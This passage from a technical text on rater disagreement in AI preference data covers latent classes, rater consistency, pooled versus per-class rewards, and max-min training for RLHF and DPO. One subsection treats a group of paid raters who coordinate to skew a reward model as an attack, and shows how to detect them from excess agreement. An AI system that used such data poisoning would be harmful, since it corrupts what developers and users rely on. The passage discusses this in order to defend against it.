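Dissenters may also share the majority's order of preference but follow it less reliably. The trust values described earlier represent this by multiplying all the majority's score differences by one factor between 0 and 1. For the thirty detail-lovers, the best-fitting factor is zero, which makes this model the same as the noise class, so giving them their own scores still lowers the deviance by 87 points.

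Suppose instead that the thirty chose the concise response 60% of the time. They might care less about brevity than the majority, or care equally but pay less attention. Comparisons that differ only in style can't distinguish these explanations, but adding a second feature gives a partial test. Suppose the majority has a gap of 1.39 for style and 2.77 for correctness. A group with gaps of 0.69 and 1.39 has the same priorities at half the strength, so multiplying both of the majority's gaps by a single factor describes it. If the gaps are 0.69 and 2.77, the group cares half as much about style but equally about correctness, which a single factor can't produce.

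Choice modelers have long argued about how far this reasoning goes. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed that some people's choices are simply more random than others'. Their model gives person n a vector of weights

β_n = σ_n β + γη_n + (1 − γ)σ_n η_n,

where β holds the average weights, η_n is the person's own departure from them, and σ_n is a positive number that economists call scale and that is larger for more consistent people. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far scale also multiplies the personal departures. In all ten data sets they tried, BIC preferred a model with varying scale to the standard one, in which tastes follow a normal distribution. Fiebig and colleagues also found signs that scale mattered more in choices about medicine and mobile phones than in choices about pizza delivery, holidays or charge cards,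 and suggested that people may differ more in consistency when the options are complicated.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in consistency but deny that such models can measure it. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of scale and taste weights, so doubling a person's scale and halving all her weights leaves every prediction the same. They argue that the newer models fit better because multiplying two distributions produces more flexible shapes, which may capture differences in taste just as well.

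Hess and Train extended the objection in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017). A scale parameter makes all of a person's weights larger or smaller together, but tastes can also be correlated for other reasons. For example, anglers who care more than average about the fish stock at a site also tend to care more about its beauty. In most versions of Fiebig and colleagues' model, one parameter has to account for all such correlations. Hess and Train therefore argue that a successful test shows at most that the data are compatible with scale differences being the only source of correlation among the weights.

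The same objection applies to scale-adjusted latent classes, which divide each taste class into more and less consistent members. Magidson (2018) recommends them partly because BIC often selects more ordinary classes than are easy to interpret. Hess and Train reply that three taste classes with two levels of consistency are six classes with restrictions on their scores. Six unrestricted classes would fit at least as well, so fitting better than three ordinary classes doesn't show that any rater is careless.

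Scale-adjusted classes use fewer parameters to describe groups that share an order of preference, and can prevent superfluous classes that differ only in strength of preference. With ten responses, two such groups need nine score differences and one scale factor instead of eighteen score differences. But an analyst shouldn't call the group with weaker preferences careless on that evidence, or compare raw scores from different scale-adjusted models without checking which group each model uses as its baseline. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that such arbitrary choices change the reported estimates.

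Separating taste from consistency requires outside information. Hess and Rose accept that a model can do this if it links scale to measured facts about the person or the task, or to a second kind of measurement, though they warn that some confusion can remain. On a rating panel, comprehension checks and response times could provide this information. Repeating questions also helps, because a rater whose answers look erratic because she cares about humor will probably choose the same response again, whereas an inattentive rater may not.

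The problem also affects DPO. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary by prompt and note that multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. They add grades of how strongly raters preferred the chosen response, treat each grade as a margin, and subtract it from the reward gap before dividing by the noise.

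Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can identify the noise only if no set of numbers, one per response, reproduces the margins as differences. Margins of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c don't help, because the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them. If the last margin is 1 instead, no such numbers exist, and the margins do help. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the model's scores for each comparison, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to identify the noise. They also show that variation in response length alone can make the estimated noise differ between prompts, so even a carefully estimated noise level may not measure raters' uncertainty.

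### A coherent class may be an attack

A class can pass the statistical tests and still not deserve to influence the results. Suppose a company pays thirty people to choose the detailed response every time because its own product gives detailed responses. Each answer provides ln 2, or 0.693, nats of evidence against coin-tossing, so giving the group its own scores lowers the deviance by about 416, compared with 116 for raters who sincerely prefer detail. The paid raters are also easier to predict. Steinhardt and colleagues mention similar incentives on review sites, where firms and artists gain by praising their own products and criticizing their rivals', and in online courses, where students can collude on one another's grades.

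BIC measures whether the data justify more parameters, so it can also reject a sincere minority for being too small. Three detail-lovers with ten answers each would lower the deviance by only about 12, which is too little for BIC to accept their class. Even if the analyst knew who they were, each would have to answer about 36 questions before the gain exceeded the penalty. Thirty people with thirty different tastes might never form a class.

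Some coordinated groups can be detected by how often their members agree. In a latent-class model, raters who share a class still choose independently, so two of the panel's detail-lovers should agree on a given pair 68% of the time. Raters following a shared script would agree every time, even if the script had them all choose the concise response on the same 20% of pairs to make each rater's total look normal.

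For each pair, the analyst should compare the raters' agreement with the agreement the fitted scores predict, because sincere raters also agree more often when one response is unusually good. She won't catch members who each choose their own exceptions at random. To look for them, the organizers need other evidence, such as accounts created on the same day, shared payment details or near-identical response times.

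Coordination doesn't prove bad faith. Members of a patients' association might discuss what makes medical advice useful and then answer alike because the discussion persuaded them. Whether their answers should count depends on whom the organizers meant to consult and what rules they set, not on how well a model fits the data.

### From evidence to a conclusion

The table assumes that the analyst has rater identifiers and has randomized the display order. If several rows apply, she should act on the most serious concern first. For example, evidence of coordination matters even if the class also predicts held-out answers well.

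| Pattern of evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With ten or more answers per rater, free scores don't beat a noise class, and the dissenters' held-out answers split evenly | Carelessness or indifference; use a noise class |
| Free scores beat a noise class, predict held-out answers and describe dissenters on a second panel; the dissenters get undisputed comparisons right, and no nuisance rule explains their choices | A group with its own preferences; give it a class |
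| A rule such as "choose the left" predicts the dissenters' answers, including on pairs designed to separate the rule from a taste | A nuisance rule; model it separately from preferences |
| The dissenters favor the same responses as the majority, and one factor shrinks all their score gaps | A shared order; keep one set of scores, and leave open whether these raters care less or answer less carefully |
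| Free scores win, but the dissenters reverse undisputed comparisons, agree more often than their scores predict or appear to share accounts | Possible sabotage or coordination; investigate before using their answers |
| Free scores predict held-out answers, but the class is missing from a second panel with different kinds of raters | Undecided; recruit a comparable panel |
| Free scores lose, but there are only a few dissenters or a few answers from each | Undecided; collect more answers from the same raters |
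| The tests conflict, or a taste and a nuisance rule predict the same answers | Undecided; add comparisons on which the explanations disagree |

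## Compare with what is known about AI preference data

The tests in the previous section are often inconclusive, and the analyst then has to rely on her prior expectations. Studies of people who rate AI responses can inform these. They suggest that raters often disagree over something visible in the responses, and that many raters contradict themselves when asked again. They provide much less evidence that dissenters form stable groups.

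### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that keep each rater's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and could declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters favored different responses, unless every preference was slight. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

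These rates alone don't count against a single set of scores. Four raters who each choose the better response 88% of the time would split on 40% of pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. Three researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to about 160%.

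| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt allows several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38 | 44 |
| | Format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| | Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | Safety | 16 | 0 |
| | The model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |
| | Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
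| | One kind of refusal or another | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14 | 24 |

In one verbosity example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. The mix of causes of disagreement depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter there but hardly at all in HelpSteer2. The samples are small, so a share of 20% has a standard error of 4 to 6 percentage points.

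Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from rater error, but their categories can't establish this because none covers careless raters. The last group covers errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. If one of the necklace raters had clicked at random, the pair would still have been categorized under verbosity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements, but nobody measured that share. The researchers also categorized only pairs on which raters disagreed. If responses differ in length just as often when raters agree, length may not be causing the disagreements.

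### What raters' reasons add

Raters' own reasons are better evidence. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts written by people, not AI systems. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their label. Of the 950 test posts without a unanimous label, 405 (42.6%) split only between hate speech and offensive. This proves little, because careless raters would also confuse neighboring categories most often.

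The highlights are more informative. For each pair of raters, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. On these 405 posts, the overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Raters who hadn't read the post would rarely highlight the same words, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of these splits. But a rater who is unsure whether a slur amounts to hatred might decide differently the next day. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate real differences from noise with three raters per post, since one misreading is enough to produce a 2–1 split.

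In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to prompts about local issues. Three participants saw each of 107 prompts, marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, and explained why. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several answers can be valid from different cultural or practical viewpoints. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted at least two responses for about 80% of prompts.

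The participants' written reasons support that interpretation better. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer. Two also accepted an answer about national identity, because it explained the tension between that identity and business norms. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. If organizers force raters who accept both responses to choose one, the data will show dissent even where nobody objects to either, which is another reason to let raters abstain.

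### Reward models miss the split

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect divided pairs by giving them smaller reward gaps. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen, strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree, with 0.5 being chance.

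| AUROC | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every rater's label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reward with a mean and a variance | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than chance at predicting which new pairs would divide people, as did two large public reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fully explain this failure, since it can represent an even split by giving both responses the same reward.

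The last two models in the table predict a spread of opinion for each response and classify a pair as divided if the spread is large. They beat chance, but the better one ranks about a third of comparisons wrongly. A large predicted spread also doesn't show whether raters have different tastes or answer carelessly.

Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. One picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters strongly disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar problem in a hate speech classifier trained on majority labels. Its confidence averaged 71% on posts it misclassified at the boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive". Training on the proportion of raters who chose each label lowered this to 65% but did not significantly improve accuracy.

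### How much better instructions could remove

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that organizers can prevent much disagreement with clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study, but they expect some to remain. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. When raters judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll want organizers to keep the disagreement.

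The advice is sensible, but Kraus and Kroll don't measure agreement before and after training. In their case study, 80 people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. All of them saw an example, did a practice question and passed an attention check, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. The test was hard because the 50 questions were chosen from those on which two automatic classifiers disagreed.

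How much raters agree depends heavily on what they judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters judged how similar two responses were, and alpha was 0.61 for similarity in form but 0.33 for similarity in meaning.

Instructions can also produce agreement by overriding people's judgment. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers so focused on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Telling raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers would likewise settle many disagreements about verbosity without changing what raters themselves prefer.

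The organizers can test new instructions by giving them to a random half of the raters and asking some questions twice. If raters contradict themselves less often, the instructions have reduced carelessness or uncertainty. If only disagreement between raters falls, the instructions have either cleared up a misreading or overridden a difference in taste, and the organizers will have to ask the raters which.

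### How often raters contradict themselves

Few studies have asked people to repeat the same comparison. The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on personal details about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The raters on the panel of 100 would repeat their choices at the same rate.

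The match is partly luck, since the standard error is at least 5 points. Some of the other 32% may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. Participants repeated their strong preferences in 74% of cases and their slight ones in 59%, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. The study kept only strong preferences for its reward model partly because of this difference. It can't show how much disagreement is persistent, because participants judged different queries and there is no disagreement between raters to compare with.

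Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, the same rater's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%). They report a median rate of 56% per rater, which is consistent with the pooled 20% only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the cases. In PluriHarms, where raters judged differently worded prompts with the same meaning, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

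Removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so organizers can't easily screen for it when recruiting.

There is very little evidence on how consistently raters agree with themselves over longer periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some images after six months, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. That is higher than the agreement between different raters in MultiPref (0.27) and HelpSteer2 (0.39), as persistent disagreement would predict. But one person's image scores are weak evidence about a panel that compares text.

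An analyst whose data has no repeated comparisons might therefore start by assuming that a rater reverses between a fifth and a third of her choices on contested pairs. The figure should be lower for clear-cut questions.

### When the groups are already known

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, combine the two explanations for raters whose groups the analyst already knows. If rater j belongs to group k, the probability that she gives item i the label a is

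θ_j × 1[a = T_ik] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a).

Here T_ik is the group's true label for the item, and 1[a = T_ik] equals 1 if a is that label and 0 otherwise. Rater j answers seriously with probability θ_j, and ξ_j describes how she answers otherwise. This is a contamination model with a separate truth for each group and a separate ε for each rater.

NUTMEG assumes that serious members of a group always agree, but in the panel's groups they sometimes disagree. A panel member who likes brevity chooses a detailed response 20% of the time, and the model has to attribute those choices to carelessness.

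Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, labeling 500 items, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that infer one label per item increasingly missed the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per item.

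Smaller groups needed many more labels per item. When the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters answered carelessly 10% of the time, five labels per item were enough to recover a 30% minority's labels with 92% accuracy. A 10% minority needed more than 15. Copying the majority's true labels would already be right 80% of the time, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes.

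The test on real data used judgments of politeness and offensiveness, with raters grouped by gender, age, race or education. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how each group would label new texts. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority vote, MACE or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly, and Ivey and colleagues suggest that these groups didn't differ systematically. When raters' personal characteristics are missing, as they are for a latent-class analyst, they propose grouping raters by behavior, but they didn't test this.

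*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement on individual items between pools of raters. This is a reason to expect some differences in preference between groups, although pools can also differ in how carefully they rate.

### From causes to classes

Even if taste causes most disagreements, raters may not divide into classes. The same person may want a short answer about necklaces and a long one about quantum mechanics. If half the raters prefer the longer answer on each prompt, but a different half each time, verbosity will explain every split even though no class of raters consistently prefers detail.

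*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that raters' preference for personalization can depend on the responses they compare. When Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, participants preferred the personalized one by 48% to 36%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, participants preferred the other one by 59% to 31%. A latent class defined by a liking for personalization would not capture this difference. A single model of which kinds of personalization people like, with the same weights for everyone, predicted 73% of held-out participants' strong preferences, compared with an average of 59% for existing reward models. Participants therefore shared much of what looked like personal taste.

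The analyst can test whether classes are stable by holding out whole topics. For example, she can estimate each rater's class from requests for advice, then predict that rater's choices on technical questions. If a taste for detail carries over, a class is a reasonable description of the rater. If it doesn't, the class weights or scores should depend on the prompt.

Inferring a rater's class takes many comparisons per rater. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided and verbosity played a part in 38% of those, so only about 15% of all pairs involve a visible dispute over length. A rater who compares six pairs will see about one of these disputes, and one who compares 26 will see about four. On the panel, a single detailed choice leaves a rater's class uncertain, but choosing the detailed response in three out of four comparisons raises the probability that she belongs to the detail class from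 0.3 to 0.87.

The median rater has six conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, and its responses were generated to differ more than usual. These features make it the public dataset to start with when looking for latent classes.

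## Train on the chosen explanation

Developers train a chatbot on the resulting scores, so the choice between the two explanations affects the responses users get. The same panel of 100 raters can lead to a chatbot that hardly ever gives detailed responses, one that gives both styles equally often, or one that gives most users the style they prefer.

### What each group receives

Suppose 70% of users share the majority's taste, 30% the minority's, and the starting model answers concisely half the time. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The chance of a concise response is therefore σ(gap/β), where the gap is a concise response's reward minus a detailed one's. The table shows how often each group gets its preferred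 style.

| Training target | Majority, β = 1 | Minority, β = 1 | Majority, β = 0.25 | Minority, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (gap 0.49) | 62% | 38% | 88% | 12% |
| Trimmed reward (gap 2.05) | 89% | 11% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| One reward per class, user's class known | 80% | 80% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Reward of the worst-off class | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At β = 1, the pooled policy reproduces the raters' 62/38 split. A weaker penalty increases the majority's share, and at β = 0.1 the minority gets detailed responses less than 1% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors in combining preferences can look minor in the reward but grow during training. If the penalty is weak enough, pooling is about as bad for the minority as trimming.

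The last row describes a max-min policy, which maximizes the reward of whichever class is worse off. If each class's scores sum to zero, moving from an even split toward brevity lowers the minority's reward and moving toward detail lowers the majority's, so the policy stays at the even split. The split would be the same if the minority had three members instead of thirty.

Developers who collect several labels per pair often train on the majority vote. With five randomly chosen raters per pair, the concise response wins 72% of the majority votes, and the fitted gap rises from 0.49 to 0.93. Voting therefore works like a mild form of trimming, even if nobody has decided that the dissenters are wrong. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the averaging objective itself disadvantages minorities, and that fixes after deployment treat only the symptoms.

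### What a single reward learns

With more kinds of response, a pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the alternatives raters see it with, so it does more than shrink the majority's preference. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF.

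At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its score would raise the likelihood. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. This result assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Real reward models tie scores together through shared features, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a linear model ranks one response below another even though every rater prefers the first.

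The Borda count favors compromises. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, who assign these rewards to summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, even though it has the lowest average reward, because it beats a randomly chosen rival 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for each of the others.

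The ranking also depends on which responses the organizers choose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although no rater's taste has changed. More data wouldn't correct this. They also estimated rewards for 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Near-copies of a response have a similar effect, because when a language model produces many versions of one answer, that answer has more influence on the other answers' win rates.

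### Why the average reward is out of reach

Shirali and colleagues recommend maximizing the average of raters' rewards instead. On the panel, the average gap is 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 1.39, or 0.55, close to the pooled 0.49. The two can differ much more if one group feels more strongly. If the minority's gap is 6 in favor of detail, the pooled answers still favor brevity by 56% to 44%, but the average gap is −0.83, which favors detail.

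No method can detect this from anonymous labels alone, because the same 56% would arise if every rater mildly preferred brevity, with a gap of 0.24, and in that case the average would favor brevity. The problem arises because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps. Doubling a gap from 3 to 6 doubles its effect on the average but raises the choice rate only from 95% to 99.8%.

If one rater of each type labels every pair, developers can recover the average gap. Suppose two equally common types have the panel's opposite tastes. Both raters choose the concise response with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and both choose the detailed one with the same probability. Among the pairs they agree on, the odds are even, which correctly gives an average gap of zero. In general, the log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the sum of the types' gaps, so dividing by the number of types gives the average.

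This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is 68% of the pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of the kind they study must discard such pairs. They tested the method on a chatbot dataset relabeled by three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest learning a reward for each type and averaging the results.

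Averaging across raters gives more weight to those who answer more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference. If a paid rater chooses the detailed response every time, the estimated reward gap between that response and the alternative has no upper limit, so a few such raters could dominate the average.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, without using scores. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best worst-case guarantee for average reward when each rater supplies one comparison. On the panel, however, it would produce only concise responses, because they win 62% of their comparisons.

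### Test MiCRo's error bound

*MiCRo* offers a mathematical argument for replacing one reward with several. It states that any single Bradley–Terry model has a cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the labels) of at least

2ρKV + H,

where K is the number of classes, each class has a share of at least ρ, V is the variance between the classes' choice probabilities, and H is the entropy that remains in an answer when the rater's class is known.

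When a concise response is compared with a detailed one, ρ is 0.3, K is 2, V is 0.09 and H is 0.500 nats. The bound is 0.608, and the pooled model's loss is 0.664. A model given each rater's class reaches a loss of 0.500.

But a mixture that isn't given the rater's class does no better than the pooled model. It predicts the same rate of 0.62, so its loss is also 0.664. The proof doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry form of the prediction, so the bound applies to every model that gives one probability per pair, including this mixture. The bound measures how much knowing the rater's class reduces the loss, which is 0.164 nats on the panel.

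The bound as stated is even weaker, because it averages each class's probability over pairs of independently drawn responses before taking the variance. By symmetry, that average is one half for every class, so V is zero. The bound is informative about disagreement only when applied to each pair separately, as above.

A mixture can predict anonymous labels slightly better than a single reward model when the same responses appear in several pairs. In the earlier example with three responses, where the pooled rates were 62%, 62% and 68%, the mixture improves on the best single model by less than 0.001 nats per answer. When each prompt has only one pair, a single reward model that is flexible enough can match every pooled rate, so the mixture predicts no better.

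### Choose the reward from the context

MiCRo's practical method does supply some information about the class. In its first stage, it trains several reward functions on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, along with a router that sets their weights from the prompt. In its second stage, the router also reads a stated criterion, such as a request for easy-to-follow instructions. For each labeled example, training

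1. multiplies each reward function's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is low if the function predicted the label well,
2. rescales the weights to add up to one, and
3. adjusts the router to predict these weights from the prompt and criterion.

If two functions start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a label, their new weights at τ = 1 are 0.8 and 0.2. The main experiments set τ to 0.001 or less, which gives almost all the weight to whichever function best predicted that single label.

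The "classes" in these experiments are criteria, such as correctness or humor, not groups of people. The router learned from 50 examples per criterion.

| Average accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| MiCRo with a stated criterion | 78.3 | 82.2 |

The fixed-weight mixture's gain on RPR doesn't contradict the argument about anonymous labels, because this mixture, like the single reward, gives one prediction per pair whatever the criterion. It improved on some criteria and got worse on others. Compared with the single reward, its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 90.5% on scientific rigor and fell from 83.8% to 62.5% on storytelling. MiCRo did better than the single reward on both datasets because it used the criterion to adjust its predictions.

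The size of the gain depends on the training data. With about 700,000 training comparisons, the single reward reached 80.0% on RPR, and MiCRo reached 81.1%.

On the panel, a prompt might show that a task calls for brevity, but it wouldn't reveal the user's group if both groups ask the same questions. MiCRo therefore needs users to state what they want, or another clue, such as their earlier conversations. Its evaluation relied on explicit and partly synthetic criteria because few public datasets record such context.

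### Personalize when the user's class is known

Developers can train a separate policy for each class, or one policy that takes the class as an input. Methods such as MoPLEx estimate scores for each class, but the deployed system still has to assign each new user to a class.

If the classes prefer different styles, a setting labeled "concise" or "detailed" may be enough. Alternatively, the system could show each new user three pairs of responses and use the style she chooses more often. With the panel's choice rates, this would place 90% of users in the right class. At β = 1, minority users would then get detailed responses 74% of the time, compared with 38% under the pooled reward. Five pairs would place 94% of users correctly.

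Demographic characteristics are easier to collect but often predict taste poorly. In the earlier example, 40% of technical staff and 20% of other raters preferred detailed responses. Most people in both groups preferred concise ones, so a system given only their occupation would have no basis for giving either group detailed responses.

### Serve the worst-off class

A max-min policy serves everyone with one model, so it doesn't need to know a user's class. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this approach to language models. Their method has two parts:

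1. Fit one reward model per class with a version of EM that assigns each rater entirely to the class that best explains her answers.
2. During reinforcement learning, find the class with the lowest average reward, update the policy to raise that reward, and repeat.

In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with different preferences. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 48.8% when the majority was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large. Its accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6% as the majority grew. With 60 training raters in two equal groups, the clustering method assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds.

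Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare it with the starting model on 50 prompts. These are averages over their three pairs of groups:

| Win rate (%) | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups in a 10:1 ratio | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Max-min | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The max-min rewards came from equally sized groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. The minority's gain of about four points is within sampling error, since each average has a standard error of about four points.

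Later work found that max-min training can fail small minorities because it learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) adds a shared layer, trained on every group's comparisons, followed by a small separate part for each group. If the panel's two groups both prefer correct answers, for example, the majority's comparisons can also help train the minority's reward to favor them.

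They tested both methods with simulated groups whose membership was known. In the movie-review task, the majority liked short text and the minority mainly liked positive text. In the math task, which resembles the panel, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

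| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Math, max-min | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math, so both methods missed much of the possible benefit. The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. On math, ordinary max-min did better when the minority was 15% or larger. Its scores also rose and fell as the minority grew, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results.

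A more basic problem is that max-min depends on the arbitrary zero point of each class's scores. Adding 2 to all the minority's scores changes no prediction about comparisons, but the minority is then never the worst-off class on the panel, and the policy serves only the majority. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the classes' rewards (plus a constant) avoid this dependence. Their result also rules out Nash welfare, the product of the classes' rewards, which *TriAlign* (2026) uses to keep majority groups from dominating the average. Developers who use either objective need to justify the zero point, for instance by measuring each class's reward relative to the starting model's responses.

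### Two ways to treat minority labels

Developers can treat minority labels differently from majority labels without fitting latent classes. Adaptive-DPO and Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) appear to treat minority labels in opposite ways.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, designed Adaptive-DPO to reduce the influence of minority labels when training image generators. They count both mistakes and unusual tastes as minority labels. When they showed one pair of images to 25 people, 18 preferred one image and seven preferred the other. Labels like those from the seven are the kind the method is designed to give less influence.

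It compares the current model with averaged earlier versions of it. For each label, it calculates how strongly these versions lean against the label on average and how much their verdicts vary. The product of the two, u, determines the label's weight:

weight = 1/(1 + ku).

For the smaller of two image generators, k is 10, so a label with u = 0.1 gets half its normal weight. The method also uses a wider margin for labels with a low u.

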